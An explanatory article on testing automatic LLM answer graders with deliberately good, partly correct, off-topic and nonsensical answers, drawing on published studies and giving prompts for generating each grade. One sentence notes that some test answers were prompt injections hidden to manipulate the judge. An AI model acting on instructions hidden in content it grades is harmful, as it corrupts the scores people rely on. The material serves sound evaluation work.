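# Testing automatic answer graders with deliberately good, flawed, off-topic and nonsensical answers

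## Why automatic graders need test answers of known quality

A judge is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that automatically scores or compares answers. Developers use judges to score benchmark tests and maintain leaderboards of competing systems, so an unnoticed fault in a judge can distort the standing of every system it scores. Judges therefore need testing, usually by comparing their scores with people's. A cheaper test uses answers of known quality. A second language model, the generator, writes several answers to the same question, typically a good one, a partly correct one, an off-topic one and a nonsensical one, and the tester checks whether the judge ranks them in that order. A collection of questions with such answers is called a graded set.

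### What a judge does

Every judge works from a prompt that contains an instruction, the question, one or two answers to it and the criteria for judging them. The criteria may be a single line or a rubric, which describes what earns each score. Some prompts also include a reference answer, which is already known to be correct. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, write this as a function that takes the instruction, the question and the answer and returns a score or a verdict, with or without an explanation.

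Suppose the question is why the Moon has phases. One answer correctly explains that the Sun lights half of the Moon and that people on Earth see the lit half from a changing angle. Another gives the Earth's shadow as the cause, which is a common mistake.

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a template in which the judge first writes its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A sound judge might give the shadow answer a 3. In pairwise judging, the judge sees both answers together and names the better one or declares a tie. Here it should pick the answer about the changing angle.

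*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between pairwise and pointwise judging. Pairwise judging becomes laborious as the number of systems grows, since ten systems make 45 pairs. Pointwise judging scales better but may miss a subtle difference between two answers, and its absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

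Reference-based judging adds the known answer to the prompt. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes the same 1-to-5 scale with and without a reference. Without one, the judge rates how truthful an answer is, and a 1 means the answer states a clear falsehood or a common misconception as fact. When the prompt includes a reference, the judge rates only how consistent the answer is with it. For the Moon question, a judge given the reference could reject the shadow answer without any knowledge of astronomy, because the reference explains the phases differently.

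Giving a grader a reference answer can greatly reduce its errors. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, then a leading model, judge answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers to each question in two orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then shown its solution as a reference, even though that solution was not guaranteed to be right. GPT-4 made mistakes when shown a faulty answer even on some problems it could solve on its own. Many open-ended questions have no single correct answer, however, so the judge has to grade them without one.

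### Checking a judge against people

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to check an automatic judge. Evaluators collect several human ratings for each item in a sample and merge them into one rating per item, the "gold label". They then measure how often the judge agrees with that label. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, is a typical example. At least two people marked each of 300 answers correct or incorrect, and a third person settled disagreements when needed. The judge matched the human label 92.67% of the time. With only 300 answers, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

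Zheng and colleagues compared the judge with individual people instead of a merged label. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers by six chatbots to 80 questions. On the first turn of each conversation, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. Counting ties lowers these rates to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which votes the evaluators counted.

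Human evaluation is also "exceptionally slow and costly", as Zheng and colleagues put it, and it is still needed when an automatic judge takes over the routine marking. For *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of 54 judges, three expert annotators labelled each of 1,994 samples, nearly 6,000 labels in all. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, experts spent an average of more than an hour on each comparison.

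In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of expert labels. They assume a medical expert charges $500 an hour and spends five minutes on each item, or about $42 a label. At that rate, 300 labels from one expert cost $12,500, and a check with several raters costs several times as much. They point out that testing automatic judges runs into the same bottleneck the judges were supposed to remove.

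Their remedy is to choose more carefully which items people label. Other models first score the whole collection. The method then looks for a small subset on which the judge agrees with those models about as much as it does over the full collection. People still have to label that subset. On average, this took 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection for the same accuracy. In a single trial, however, it beat random selection only 53.8% of the time, so a tester who runs it once cannot count on the saving.

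Human grades also go out of date. In *BLEURT*, a paper on scoring machine-written text, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) warned of "quality drifts", in which systems improve and a scoring program trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019. The old ratings are still correct for the old answers, but newer systems make different mistakes. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) note that the existing collections of human judgments are mostly in English. A team checking a judge in Czech or Hausa may have no existing judgments to use.

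Human graders also disagree with one another. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a project on German tax law, three evaluators with a tax-law background graded 20 statements and agreed completely on only 3. The automatic judge still tracked the average of the human scores quite well (a rank correlation of 0.718, where 1 would be a perfect match). Averaging gives a usable signal even when experts disagree, but it requires paying more of them.

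*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an automatic judge to classify how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. On one fine-grained distinction, the judge's agreement with a human expert was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human experts was 0.54. When experts agree only this much, a judge can hardly be expected to do much better against their labels, and a score of 0.52 doesn't show whether the judge is poor or the distinction is unclear. Similarly, in *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

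How much people disagree depends heavily on what they have to decide. In *MKA* (2026), another test of AI systems on professional tasks, human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time because the rubrics asked for objective checks, such as a computed value or a required field. The judge reached 96.2%, and in this case the shortfall does suggest errors by the judge. Guerdan and colleagues explain how disagreement arises on more subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. When a rater thinks that both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers, a form that allows only one forces an arbitrary choice. Two raters with the same view can then give opposite labels, and merging their labels hides the fact that both answers were acceptable.

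Even a good agreement figure covers only the kinds of answer in the sample. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Judge Reliability Harness*, which describes a set of testing tools from the research organisation RAND, that agreement on a small human-graded sample gives limited assurance about how a judge will treat ordinary variations in wording, layout or length. A tester who wants to know how a judge handles a particular fault needs answers that contain it, and real systems may take a long time to produce enough of them.

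### Quality known by construction

The alternative is to settle the quality before the answer exists. Instead of collecting answers and asking people how good each one is, the tester asks the generator for an answer at a stated level and uses that level as the label. The requested level is the intended grade. In the words of Eigler and colleagues, the "quality ordering is known by construction". They had language models rewrite correct texts at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase at level 0 to severe invention at level 5, and used the level number where a human rating would normally go. They were testing automatic scoring formulas and not judges, but the principle carries over. (Whether results obtained this way predict agreement with people is a separate question, and one for experiment.)

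For the Moon question, the generator might produce the correct explanation, the shadow explanation and a fluent paragraph about tides. If a judge gives the tides paragraph a 7 and the correct explanation a 6, the tester knows this is a mistake without consulting an astronomer. The tester also doesn't have to decide whether the correct explanation deserves an 8 or a 9, because the test depends only on how answers to the same question rank, and a ranking is much easier to be sure of than an absolute score. To add questions on another subject, the tester can run the generator again instead of hiring experts in that subject.

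All of this rests on one assumption, that realised quality follows the intended grade. Realised quality is how good the answer actually turned out to be. Write g for the intended grade of an answer and q for its realised quality. For any two answers a and b to the same question, the method needs

g(a) > g(b) ⇒ q(a) > q(b).

If answer a was generated to be better than answer b, it must actually be better. Only the order matters, so the quality levels need not be evenly spaced and the top answer need not be perfect. Doddapaneni and colleagues rely on the same point when they compare an original answer with a deliberately damaged copy. They checked a quarter of the originals by hand and found them largely correct, but note that small flaws in the originals matter little as long as the damaged copy is clearly worse.

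If test answers don't have their intended quality, the test can fail an accurate judge or pass an inaccurate one. A generator asked to write a partly correct answer may write an entirely correct one, and a judge that rightly rates it equal to the good answer is then marked wrong. The "good" answer may also contain one of the generator's misconceptions, in which case a judge with the same misconception will pass while a better-informed judge may fail.

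When Doddapaneni and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to plant specific errors in answers and explain each one, it sometimes strayed from the requested error, and sometimes explained the error properly but left it out of the answer, so they reviewed every altered answer by hand. Dev and colleagues generate answers for each point on a scoring scale, then have a second model check that each answer matches its intended level, and try again if it doesn't. A model or person that does this checking is called a validator. Validation adds work, but confirming that an answer contains a known error is usually less work than grading it from scratch.

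### Forerunners

Testing a language system through relations between its outputs predates language-model judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that borrows from software engineering the practice of testing a program only by its inputs and outputs. Some of its tests use batches of simple labelled examples, while others need no labels. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city in a tweet to an airline, and passes if the result stays the same. A directional test changes something relevant and passes if the result moves in the expected direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

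Graded sets most closely resemble the directional test. Ribeiro and colleagues added phrases such as "You are lame." to tweets and checked that programs for detecting sentiment did not rate the tweets as more positive. Google's commercial program failed in 34.6% of cases. The researchers didn't need to label the tweets first, because the test only compared the ratings before and after the change. Doddapaneni and colleagues cite CheckList as a model for their work on judges. Most of their 2,400 altered answers should get a lower score than the originals, while 516 should get the same score.

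*BLEURT* belongs to a different line of work, in which researchers deliberately damage text in bulk. Sellam and colleagues took 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia and made about 6.5 million altered versions. They blanked out words and let a language model fill the gaps, translated sentences into another language and back, or deleted words. They trained a scoring program on these pairs, then trained it further on a much smaller number of human ratings. On translations from 2017, adding the training on altered pairs raised the program's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.598 to 0.625. They used the damaged text to train the scoring program rather than to test it, a distinction that Eigler and colleagues draw when they describe their own method. Sellam and colleagues also labelled the altered sentences with the outputs of existing scoring formulas and other automatic signals,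 not with intended grades.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) is the closest forerunner in spirit, though it differs most in practice. For the paper, experts slightly edited items from existing tests, usually so that the correct answer changed. One item pairs a photograph with a sentence that correctly describes it as showing two chow dogs facing each other. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the sentence false. A system passes a contrast set only if it answers every version correctly. Across ten collections, systems did markedly worse on the edited items than on the originals, in some cases by up to 25%.

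Gardner and colleagues kept the edits minimal because they wanted to test systems near the boundary between one correct answer and another, where reliance on superficial cues leads to errors. They estimated that 1,000 items would take about a person-week and advised against automating the work, since a program that can move an example across the boundary must usually be able to do the task already. "Easier examples can be automated", they wrote, and graded sets use examples of that kind. The answers in a graded set are deliberately very different from one another. A correct explanation of the Moon's phases shares hardly any sentences with a string of nonsense, and a generator can write both even if it can't tell a subtle error from a correct statement.

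## What the four grades of answer are and what each one tests

Here is an answer of each of the four usual grades to the question "Why does the Moon show phases?"

- Good: "The Moon gives off no light of its own. The Sun lights the half that faces it, and the Moon orbits the Earth about once a month, so we see the lit half from a changing angle. At full moon we see all of it, at new moon none, and in between a crescent or some larger part."
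- Partly correct: "The Moon gives off no light of its own, and the Sun lights the half that faces it. As the Moon orbits the Earth, it moves through the Earth's shadow. The shadow covers part of the lit half, and the part that stays bright is the crescent we see."
- Off-topic: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin walked on the surface while Michael Collins stayed in orbit. Five more crews had landed by the end of 1972, and the astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil."
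- Nonsensical: "The Moon shows phases because each crescent is older than its own Tuesday. The light agrees with the staircase until the orbit learns to spell, and then a quiet number melts sideways. At full moon the reason is round on the inside."

The good and partly correct answers begin the same way but give different causes for the crescent. The Earth's shadow falls on the Moon during a lunar eclipse, which happens only at full moon and at most a few times a year. The shadow can't reach a crescent moon because it points away from the Sun, while a crescent moon is on the Sun's side of the sky.

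### What each answer tests

The good answer tests whether the judge gives credit for a correct answer. Its score is also the baseline that the other three answers should fall below.

The partly correct answer tests knowledge and attention to error. To mark it down, a judge has to know that the shadow isn't the cause and notice the mistake after two accurate statements. An answer can also be partly correct because it leaves something out, for example if it explains only that the Sun lights half of the Moon. In *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, a competition in marking students' science answers by computer, Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) limited the label "partially correct incomplete" to answers of this kind, which contain some but not all of the information in the reference answer. A tester should decide which kind to use, since a judge may catch a false statement and still miss an omission.

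The off-topic answer tests whether the judge takes the question into account. Everything in the answer is true and well written, so a judge that checks only facts and style would not mark it down. In *Dr3*, a paper on keeping language models on topic, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define an off-topic answer as one that is irrelevant to the original question, such as "Barack Obama" in answer to "In which year was David Beckham's wife born?" Any year, even the wrong one, would be on topic. They had a language model list possible answers to each question and then check whether the given answer was among them. It classified 92.8% of answers correctly, so a judge can often recognise an off-topic answer without knowing the right one. The answer about the Moon landings is less obviously off-topic because, like the question, it concerns the Moon.

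The nonsensical answer tests whether the judge evaluates meaning. It is grammatical, repeats words from the question and includes the word "because", so a judge that relies on surface features could mistake it for an explanation. Rejecting it requires no knowledge of astronomy.

### Copied references, one-word answers and repeated questions

A judge can agree fairly well with people and still get obvious cases wrong. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found this in *Judging the Judges*, which tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The models marked short answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answers in the prompt. The task was clear enough that individual human markers matched the majority human verdict 98.5% of the time.

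The researchers then had the judges grade four artificial answers to every question: a word-for-word copy of a reference answer, which is always correct, and three that are always incorrect ("Yes", "Sure" and a repetition of the question). Many judges sometimes rejected even the copied reference. They generally recognized the repeated question as incorrect but were less reliable on "Yes" and "Sure". Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, misjudged a significant number of these artificial answers. On real answers, its agreement with people was 0.69, compared with 0.88 for the best judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

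Thakur and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that when an answer has nothing to do with the question, a judge may mark one of the reference answers by mistake. Leniency may also contribute. They modelled each judge as reaching the right verdict on some share of the answers and guessing on the rest, and estimated that when Llama-2 70B guessed, it guessed "correct" 99% of the time. But leniency can't be the whole explanation, because a lenient judge should also accept the repeated question.

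Plausible wrong answers gave the better judges much less trouble. The researchers sorted the mistakes in 900 answers from a weaker model and counted how many of each kind the judges caught. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were not specific enough, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" for Edward VI. For Llama-3 70B the figures were 96.6% and 23.3%. (Some human teachers would accept "Edward" too, so part of this gap may reflect a strict marking scheme.)

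### Knowledge and reference answers

The judges in that study had the reference answer in the prompt. Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own ability to answer the question, and *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly.

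The table shows how closely GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, agreed with the experts when it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer. As before, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

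The last row shows that the judge, given an expert's answer, did nearly as well on the questions GPT-4o got wrong as on the others, so its earlier trouble came mostly from a lack of knowledge rather than from these questions being harder to mark. The other judges showed the same pattern. Without a reference, Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 0.67 on questions it could answer and -0.08, slightly worse than chance, on questions it couldn't.

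The middle row qualifies a result from the previous section, where GPT-4 made fewer mistakes marking mathematics after solving the problem itself. A judge's own solution helps when it is right, but a wrong one makes the marking worse because the judge compares each answer with its own mistake. Krumdick and colleagues also checked the GPT-4-written reference answers that came with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

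The partly correct answer tests different things on different questions. Most current models can explain why the Moon has phases, so an answer that attributes them to Earth's shadow mainly tests whether the judge detects the error. On a question about lease accounting, an equally clear error might get past a careful judge that lacks the knowledge to recognize it. A tester can tell these two kinds of failure apart by first having the judge answer each question itself.

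A judge given a reference answer should not need to know the answer itself, but only if it uses the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers in four collections of factual questions with wrong ones. For example, the reference for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell, an American actor. The judge's task was to mark answers against the reference, so it should have marked "Bing Russell" as correct.

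When a random name or term of the same type replaced the reference answer, GPT-4o accepted answers that matched the replacement only 14% to 43% of the time, depending on the collection. When the replacement was wrong but plausible, it accepted 60% to 80%. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, was almost unaffected and accepted at least 98% in every case. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones from the same family.

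The judges' own beliefs seem to be the cause, since changing the reference made almost no difference to a judge's accuracy when the replacement matched what it already believed. On one collection, random replacements lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37 percentage points, and telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss to 23. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss from 49 points to 66 on a collection of science questions.

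In *No Free Labels*, by contrast, wrong references misled the judges badly. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average agreement with experts fell from 0.46 without a reference to 0.21 with a wrong one. But those references were expert answers to difficult questions with an error edited in, while many of Lee and colleagues' replacements were absurd answers to easy ones. A judge is probably more likely to follow a wrong reference when it looks plausible and the judge has no confident answer of its own.

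If a judge has the reference in its prompt and marks down the shadow answer, it may be using the reference or its own knowledge, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Having it grade the same answers with and without the reference helps to separate the two.

### How the order depends on the rubric

The usual order, from good down to nonsensical, assumes a rubric for overall quality, and other rubrics can change it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so a true but irrelevant answer is truthful. It scores informativeness separately, and a false answer can do well on that score. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), whose rater instructions make the same distinction, gives the example of answering "7 years of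 bad luck" when asked what happens if you smash a mirror. That answer is false but informative, because it addresses the question.

Lin and colleagues published a fixed score for each type of answer. A true fact gets 1.0 for truth, an answer with no truth value 0.5, a mixture of true and false 0.1, and a falsehood 0.0. For informativeness, a full answer gets 1.0, an answer that sidesteps the question 0.2 and an irrelevant one 0.0. They also report the two scores multiplied together. Matching the Moon answers to the nearest types gives roughly these scores:

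| Answer | Truth | Informativeness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partly correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Off-topic | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Nonsensical | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On truth, the answer about the Moon landings ties with the good answer, and the partly correct shadow explanation comes last, below nonsense. The product is meant to reward answers that are both true and informative, but it still ranks the Moon landings answer above the shadow explanation. A judge that followed this rubric exactly would therefore fail a test based on the usual order.

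Rubrics for overall quality match the usual order more closely, except that they don't separate the two lowest grades. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a study of alternatives to language-model judges, uses a six-level scale on which a partly correct answer gets 3. Level 1 is for an answer that is "wrong, harmful, or ignores the request", so the off-topic and nonsensical answers both belong there. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) gives a nonsensical or irrelevant answer 0 out of 5 for reasoning. One can argue for ranking either kind of answer higher, since the off-topic one contains information and the nonsensical one appears to attempt the question.

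*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), a paper on training models with machine-written text, has a writing-quality rubric that covers coherence, reasoning, relevance and style, but not factual accuracy. The shadow explanation is coherent and relevant, so it could reasonably get the same score as the good answer. The lowest level again includes both nonsensical and irrelevant answers, but the answer about the Moon landings might qualify for the level above, which includes answers only tangentially related to the topic.

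Four answers make six pairs. In the next table, "safe" means that the rubric clearly puts the first answer above the second.

| Pair | Overall quality | Truthfulness | Informativeness | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, partly correct | safe | safe | tie | unclear |
| Good, off-topic | safe | tie | safe | safe |
| Good, nonsensical | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Partly correct, off-topic | safe | reversed | safe | safe |
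| Partly correct, nonsensical | safe | reversed or unclear | safe | safe |
| Off-topic, nonsensical | tie | safe | unclear | unclear |

The "reversed or unclear" entry depends on how one reads the nonsense. The nonsensical answer scores above the partly correct one if "each crescent is older than its own Tuesday" has no truth value, but below it if that sentence is false.

Only the good and nonsensical pair is safe under all four rubrics. Five of the six pairs are safe under an overall-quality rubric, which is why graded sets are usually used with such rubrics. Only three pairs are safe under a rubric that allows just "correct" or "incorrect", because every answer except the good one is incorrect. The experts in *No Free Labels* marked answers this way, and a single error made the whole answer incorrect.

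The tester therefore has to set the order and the rubric together. If the rubric doesn't separate the off-topic answer from the nonsensical one, it is simplest to give both the same intended grade. The condition from the previous section then doesn't apply to this pair, because it covers only answers with different intended grades. A finer scale doesn't determine which of the two should rank higher. *To Jev or Not to Jev* also has a 100-point version in which the judge is told to give different responses different scores, but its wording provides no reason to rank either of these answers first.

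### The missing grade

The four answers don't include one that is fluent, on topic and entirely wrong. Such an answer might read: "The Moon shines with its own light, which comes from hot gas below the surface. Over two weeks the gas cools from one side to the other, so the bright part shrinks to a crescent and then disappears. The gas then heats up again, and the Moon grows back to full."

Leaving out the wholly wrong answer makes the test easier to pass without knowledge. A judge that checks only whether an answer makes sense and addresses the question would score the good and partly correct answers equally, the off-topic answer lower and the nonsensical one lowest. It would get four of the five safe pairs right, failing only to separate good from partly correct. Including the wholly wrong answer adds two safe pairs, because both the good answer and the partly correct one should beat it.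 The same judge would get both wrong, so its result would fall from four out of five to four out of seven.

Real systems often give answers that address the question but are wrong. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested in 2021 gave false but informative answers to 42% of the questions, compared with 6% for a person. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the share of informative answers rose from 73% to 98%, while the share of truthful ones fell from 37% to 20%. The questions were chosen to provoke misconceptions, and the models are now very old. Gao and colleagues found that about a third of the incorrect answers in their sample were off-topic, so about two thirds were on topic.

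Students make this kind of mistake too. Dzikovska and colleagues used a separate label, "contradictory", for answers that explicitly contradict the reference. In a collection on basic electronics, 28% of the test answers were contradictory, 3% were irrelevant, and 5%, such as "I don't know", had no subject content. In a second collection, covering 15 areas of science, 9% were contradictory and 27% irrelevant. How much the missing grade matters therefore depends on the answers the judge will mark.

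A judge with a reference answer can catch a wholly wrong answer fairly easily, as the 98.3% for wrong names in *Judging the Judges* suggests. Without a reference, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, as it does with the shadow answer. It is less clear whether a wholly wrong answer should rank above or below off-topic and nonsensical ones. Lin and colleagues point out that informative falsehoods are more likely to deceive people, which is a reason to rank them last, but the six-level scale in *To Jev or Not to Jev* puts all three kinds of answer on level 1. Unless the rubric ranks the three, a tester who adds a wholly wrong answer should compare it only with the good and partly correct ones.

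## Prompting a model to write answers of each grade

A tester builds a graded set one question at a time, in six steps:

1. Choose a question whose answer someone can check.
2. Find or write a reference answer.
3. Describe the intended grade in a prompt that also contains the question and, where it helps, the reference answer.
4. Run the generator.
5. Remove any remarks that reveal the grade.
6. Save the answer with its intended grade as the label, and keep the label out of the judge's prompt.

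For the first step, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) started with 80 questions written for comparing chatbots and kept 40. It dropped the mathematics, coding and estimation questions because marking the answers can take expertise, and the role-play and creative writing questions because opinions about the answers differ too much. A tester who already has reference answers can keep the mathematics questions.

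The reference answer matters because the model writing the answers can make mistakes. Bexte and Zesch (2025), in *Is Lunch Free Yet?*, gave school science questions to a small version of DeepSeek-v2, without reference answers, and asked for answers of several kinds. For each of three questions, they and an assistant checked 50 answers of each kind. Only 57 of the 150 answers meant to be correct were correct. Each call asked for ten answers, which may have made the task harder, and current models are much stronger. Still, a reference answer from a textbook or an expert reduces the risk of such mistakes.

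The saved record should also include the generator's name, the full prompt and any planted error, meaning a specific fault the tester wanted in the answer. If one prompt turns out to produce bad answers, the tester can find and replace them all.

### A prompt for each grade

These prompts are filled in for the Moon question. To use them for another question, a tester replaces the question, the reference answer, the error and the substitute subject.

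Good:

```
Write a good answer to the question below.

Question: Why does the Moon show phases?
Reference answer: The Sun lights the half of the Moon that faces it.
As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see the lit half from a changing angle.

- Include everything in the reference answer, in your own words.
- Add only facts that you are sure of and that agree with it.
- Write three sentences of plain text, about 50 words in total.
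- Output only the answer.
```

Partly correct:

```
I am testing an automatic grader and need a partly correct answer.

Question: Why does the Moon show phases?
Reference answer: The Sun lights the half of the Moon that faces it.
As the Moon orbits the Earth, we see the lit half from a changing angle.
Error to include: The Earth's shadow causes the phases.

- Begin with one or two true statements from the reference answer.
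- Then give the error as the explanation, with confidence.
- Do not correct the error, hint at it or express doubt.
- Write three sentences of plain text, about 50 words in total.
- Write "ANSWER:" and then the answer. On a new line, write "ERROR:",
  copy the sentence with the error and explain why it is wrong.
```

Off-topic:

```
I am testing an automatic grader and need an off-topic answer.

Question: Why does the Moon show phases?
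Write about this instead: the Apollo Moon landings

- Write only true statements about the new subject.
- Do not answer any part of the question.
- Do not mention the question or the change of subject.
- Write three sentences of plain text, about 50 words in total.
- Output only the answer.
```

Nonsensical:

```
I am testing an automatic grader and need a nonsensical answer.

Question: Why does the Moon show phases?

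- Write grammatical sentences that have no coherent meaning.
- Use some words from the question, and use "because" at least once.
- Do not include any real explanation, or any comment on the nonsense.
- Write three sentences of plain text, about 50 words in total.
- Output only the answer.
```

The prompts for the three lower grades begin by stating their purpose, because a model trained to be accurate may otherwise refuse or write a better answer than requested. To get an answer that is partly correct because it is incomplete, the tester can replace the error line with the fact to omit, here the changing angle, and change the instructions to match.

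The separate "ERROR" line follows Wu and Aji, who prompted GPT-4 to list and explain each error outside the answer. This gives the generator somewhere else to put its explanation and the tester a note of what to look for. The tester saves the note but shows the judge only the answer. Wu and Aji let GPT-4 choose the errors. Naming the error in advance takes more work but makes the result easier to check.

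### Writing, damaging or borrowing

Each of the four prompts describes a grade, and the generator writes an answer from scratch to match it. A tester can also have the generator make a good answer worse, or can reuse a real answer to a different question.

Free writing can produce an answer of any grade for any question. Bexte and Zesch used it to produce five kinds of answer, which are close to the usual four grades: correct, partly correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, and "non-domain", which covers replies with no subject content. Their prompt told the model to act as a school teacher thinking of answers that students might give, and asked for one kind at a time. They collected 100 answers of each kind for each of 84 questions, 42,000 in all, and used them to train small scoring programs, not to test judges.

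People can also write such answers by hand. For *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?* (2023), experts wrote ten answers to one question and 14 to each of seven others, ranging from very good to nonsense. One type stated the opposite of the sample solution in good style. This is close to a wholly wrong answer, which the usual four grades leave out. Two other types were prompt injections, instructions hidden in an answer to manipulate the judge.

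Answers written freely differ in many ways besides the intended one. The good answer about the Moon and the shadow answer have different sentences and details, so a lower score for the shadow answer doesn't prove that the judge detected the error.

Damaging a good answer avoids most of this problem. In the good answer about the Moon, the generator could replace "so we see the lit half from a changing angle" with "so the Earth's shadow covers part of the lit half" and leave the rest alone. If the score falls by more than it varies between runs on the same text, the change caused the drop. The generator also needs less knowledge of the subject. In their prompts for damaging answers, Eigler and colleagues instructed the model to treat the original as true, so it only had to contradict the text. The original must therefore be free of mistakes, because contradicting one can accidentally correct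 it.

The sentences left unchanged can also cause problems. The good answer ends by correctly describing how much of the Moon we see at full moon and new moon. The damaged answer keeps that description, so it contains more correct information than the shadow answer written from scratch, and a judge could reasonably score it higher. Damaging a good answer is also an awkward way to produce an off-topic one, since none of the original explanation should remain.

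A tester can get an off-topic answer without prompting a model by borrowing a real answer to another question, which is usually true and well written. Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026), in *Little Brains, Big Feats*, used this method to test 12 judges. They had five Russian-language collections of questions with reference answers and supporting passages. To make a bad example, they could combine a question from one collection with an answer from a second, a reference answer from a third and a passage from a fourth. They labelled these mismatched sets 0 and the original sets 1.

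The task was very easy for the judges. On F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.94 and 1.00, and eight of the 12 scored 1.00. Because of this ceiling effect, the test cannot be used to distinguish between them. The judges' scores for the bad examples were a little more informative. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, gave them an average of 0.22 out of 1, while the other 11 judges gave 0.05 or less.

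This is partly because the answer in a mismatched set could conflict with the question, the reference answer and the passage at once. A tester can make the task harder by replacing only the answer, using one from a related question. The answer about the Moon landings, for example, would suit the question "When did people first walk on the Moon?" But the closer the two questions are, the more likely the borrowed answer is to fit by accident. This will happen often with yes-or-no questions, since a borrowed "yes" may well be right.

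A tester can combine the three methods for one question. For example, the tester might have the generator write the good and nonsensical answers, damage the good answer to make the partly correct one, and borrow the off-topic one.

### Calls, examples and temperature

A tester can ask for all four answers in a single call to the generator. This is cheaper than four separate calls, and the generator can make each answer different from the earlier ones while keeping their lengths similar. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of bias in judges, includes a prompt for writing a better and a worse version of an official answer in one call. The worse version must be factually correct and about as long as the better one, and worse only in clarity, coherence and how well it satisfies the user.

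Asking a model for too much at once can make its answers for different grades too similar. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the Feedback Collection, a set of 100,000 graded answers for training a judge. It has 1,000 rubrics, 20 questions or tasks for each rubric, and one answer to each question for every score from 1 to 5. In early experiments they asked for every component at once, and the answers for different scores came out much alike.

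They then used one call to write the question and its reference answer, and a separate call for each score, in which GPT-4 wrote an answer that deserved the score and then explained why. In the early experiments they had also asked for other material, such as explanations, so the problem may be smaller when a single call produces only four short answers. Separate calls are still the safer choice, and a set of 200 questions would need only 800 of them. The generator can't compare its answers across separate calls, but the tester can make up for this by including the good answer in the prompt for the partly correct one.

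Worked examples in the prompt can show the generator how bad an answer should be, but they don't always help. Eigler and colleagues measured how well their damaged answers could replace human ratings for ranking scoring formulas, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On questions in Czech, adding examples raised the score from 0.777 to 0.917 for Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 0.956 to 0.871 for Qwen 3 30B. A tester who uses examples should vary the type of error in them, because the generator may copy any pattern they share.

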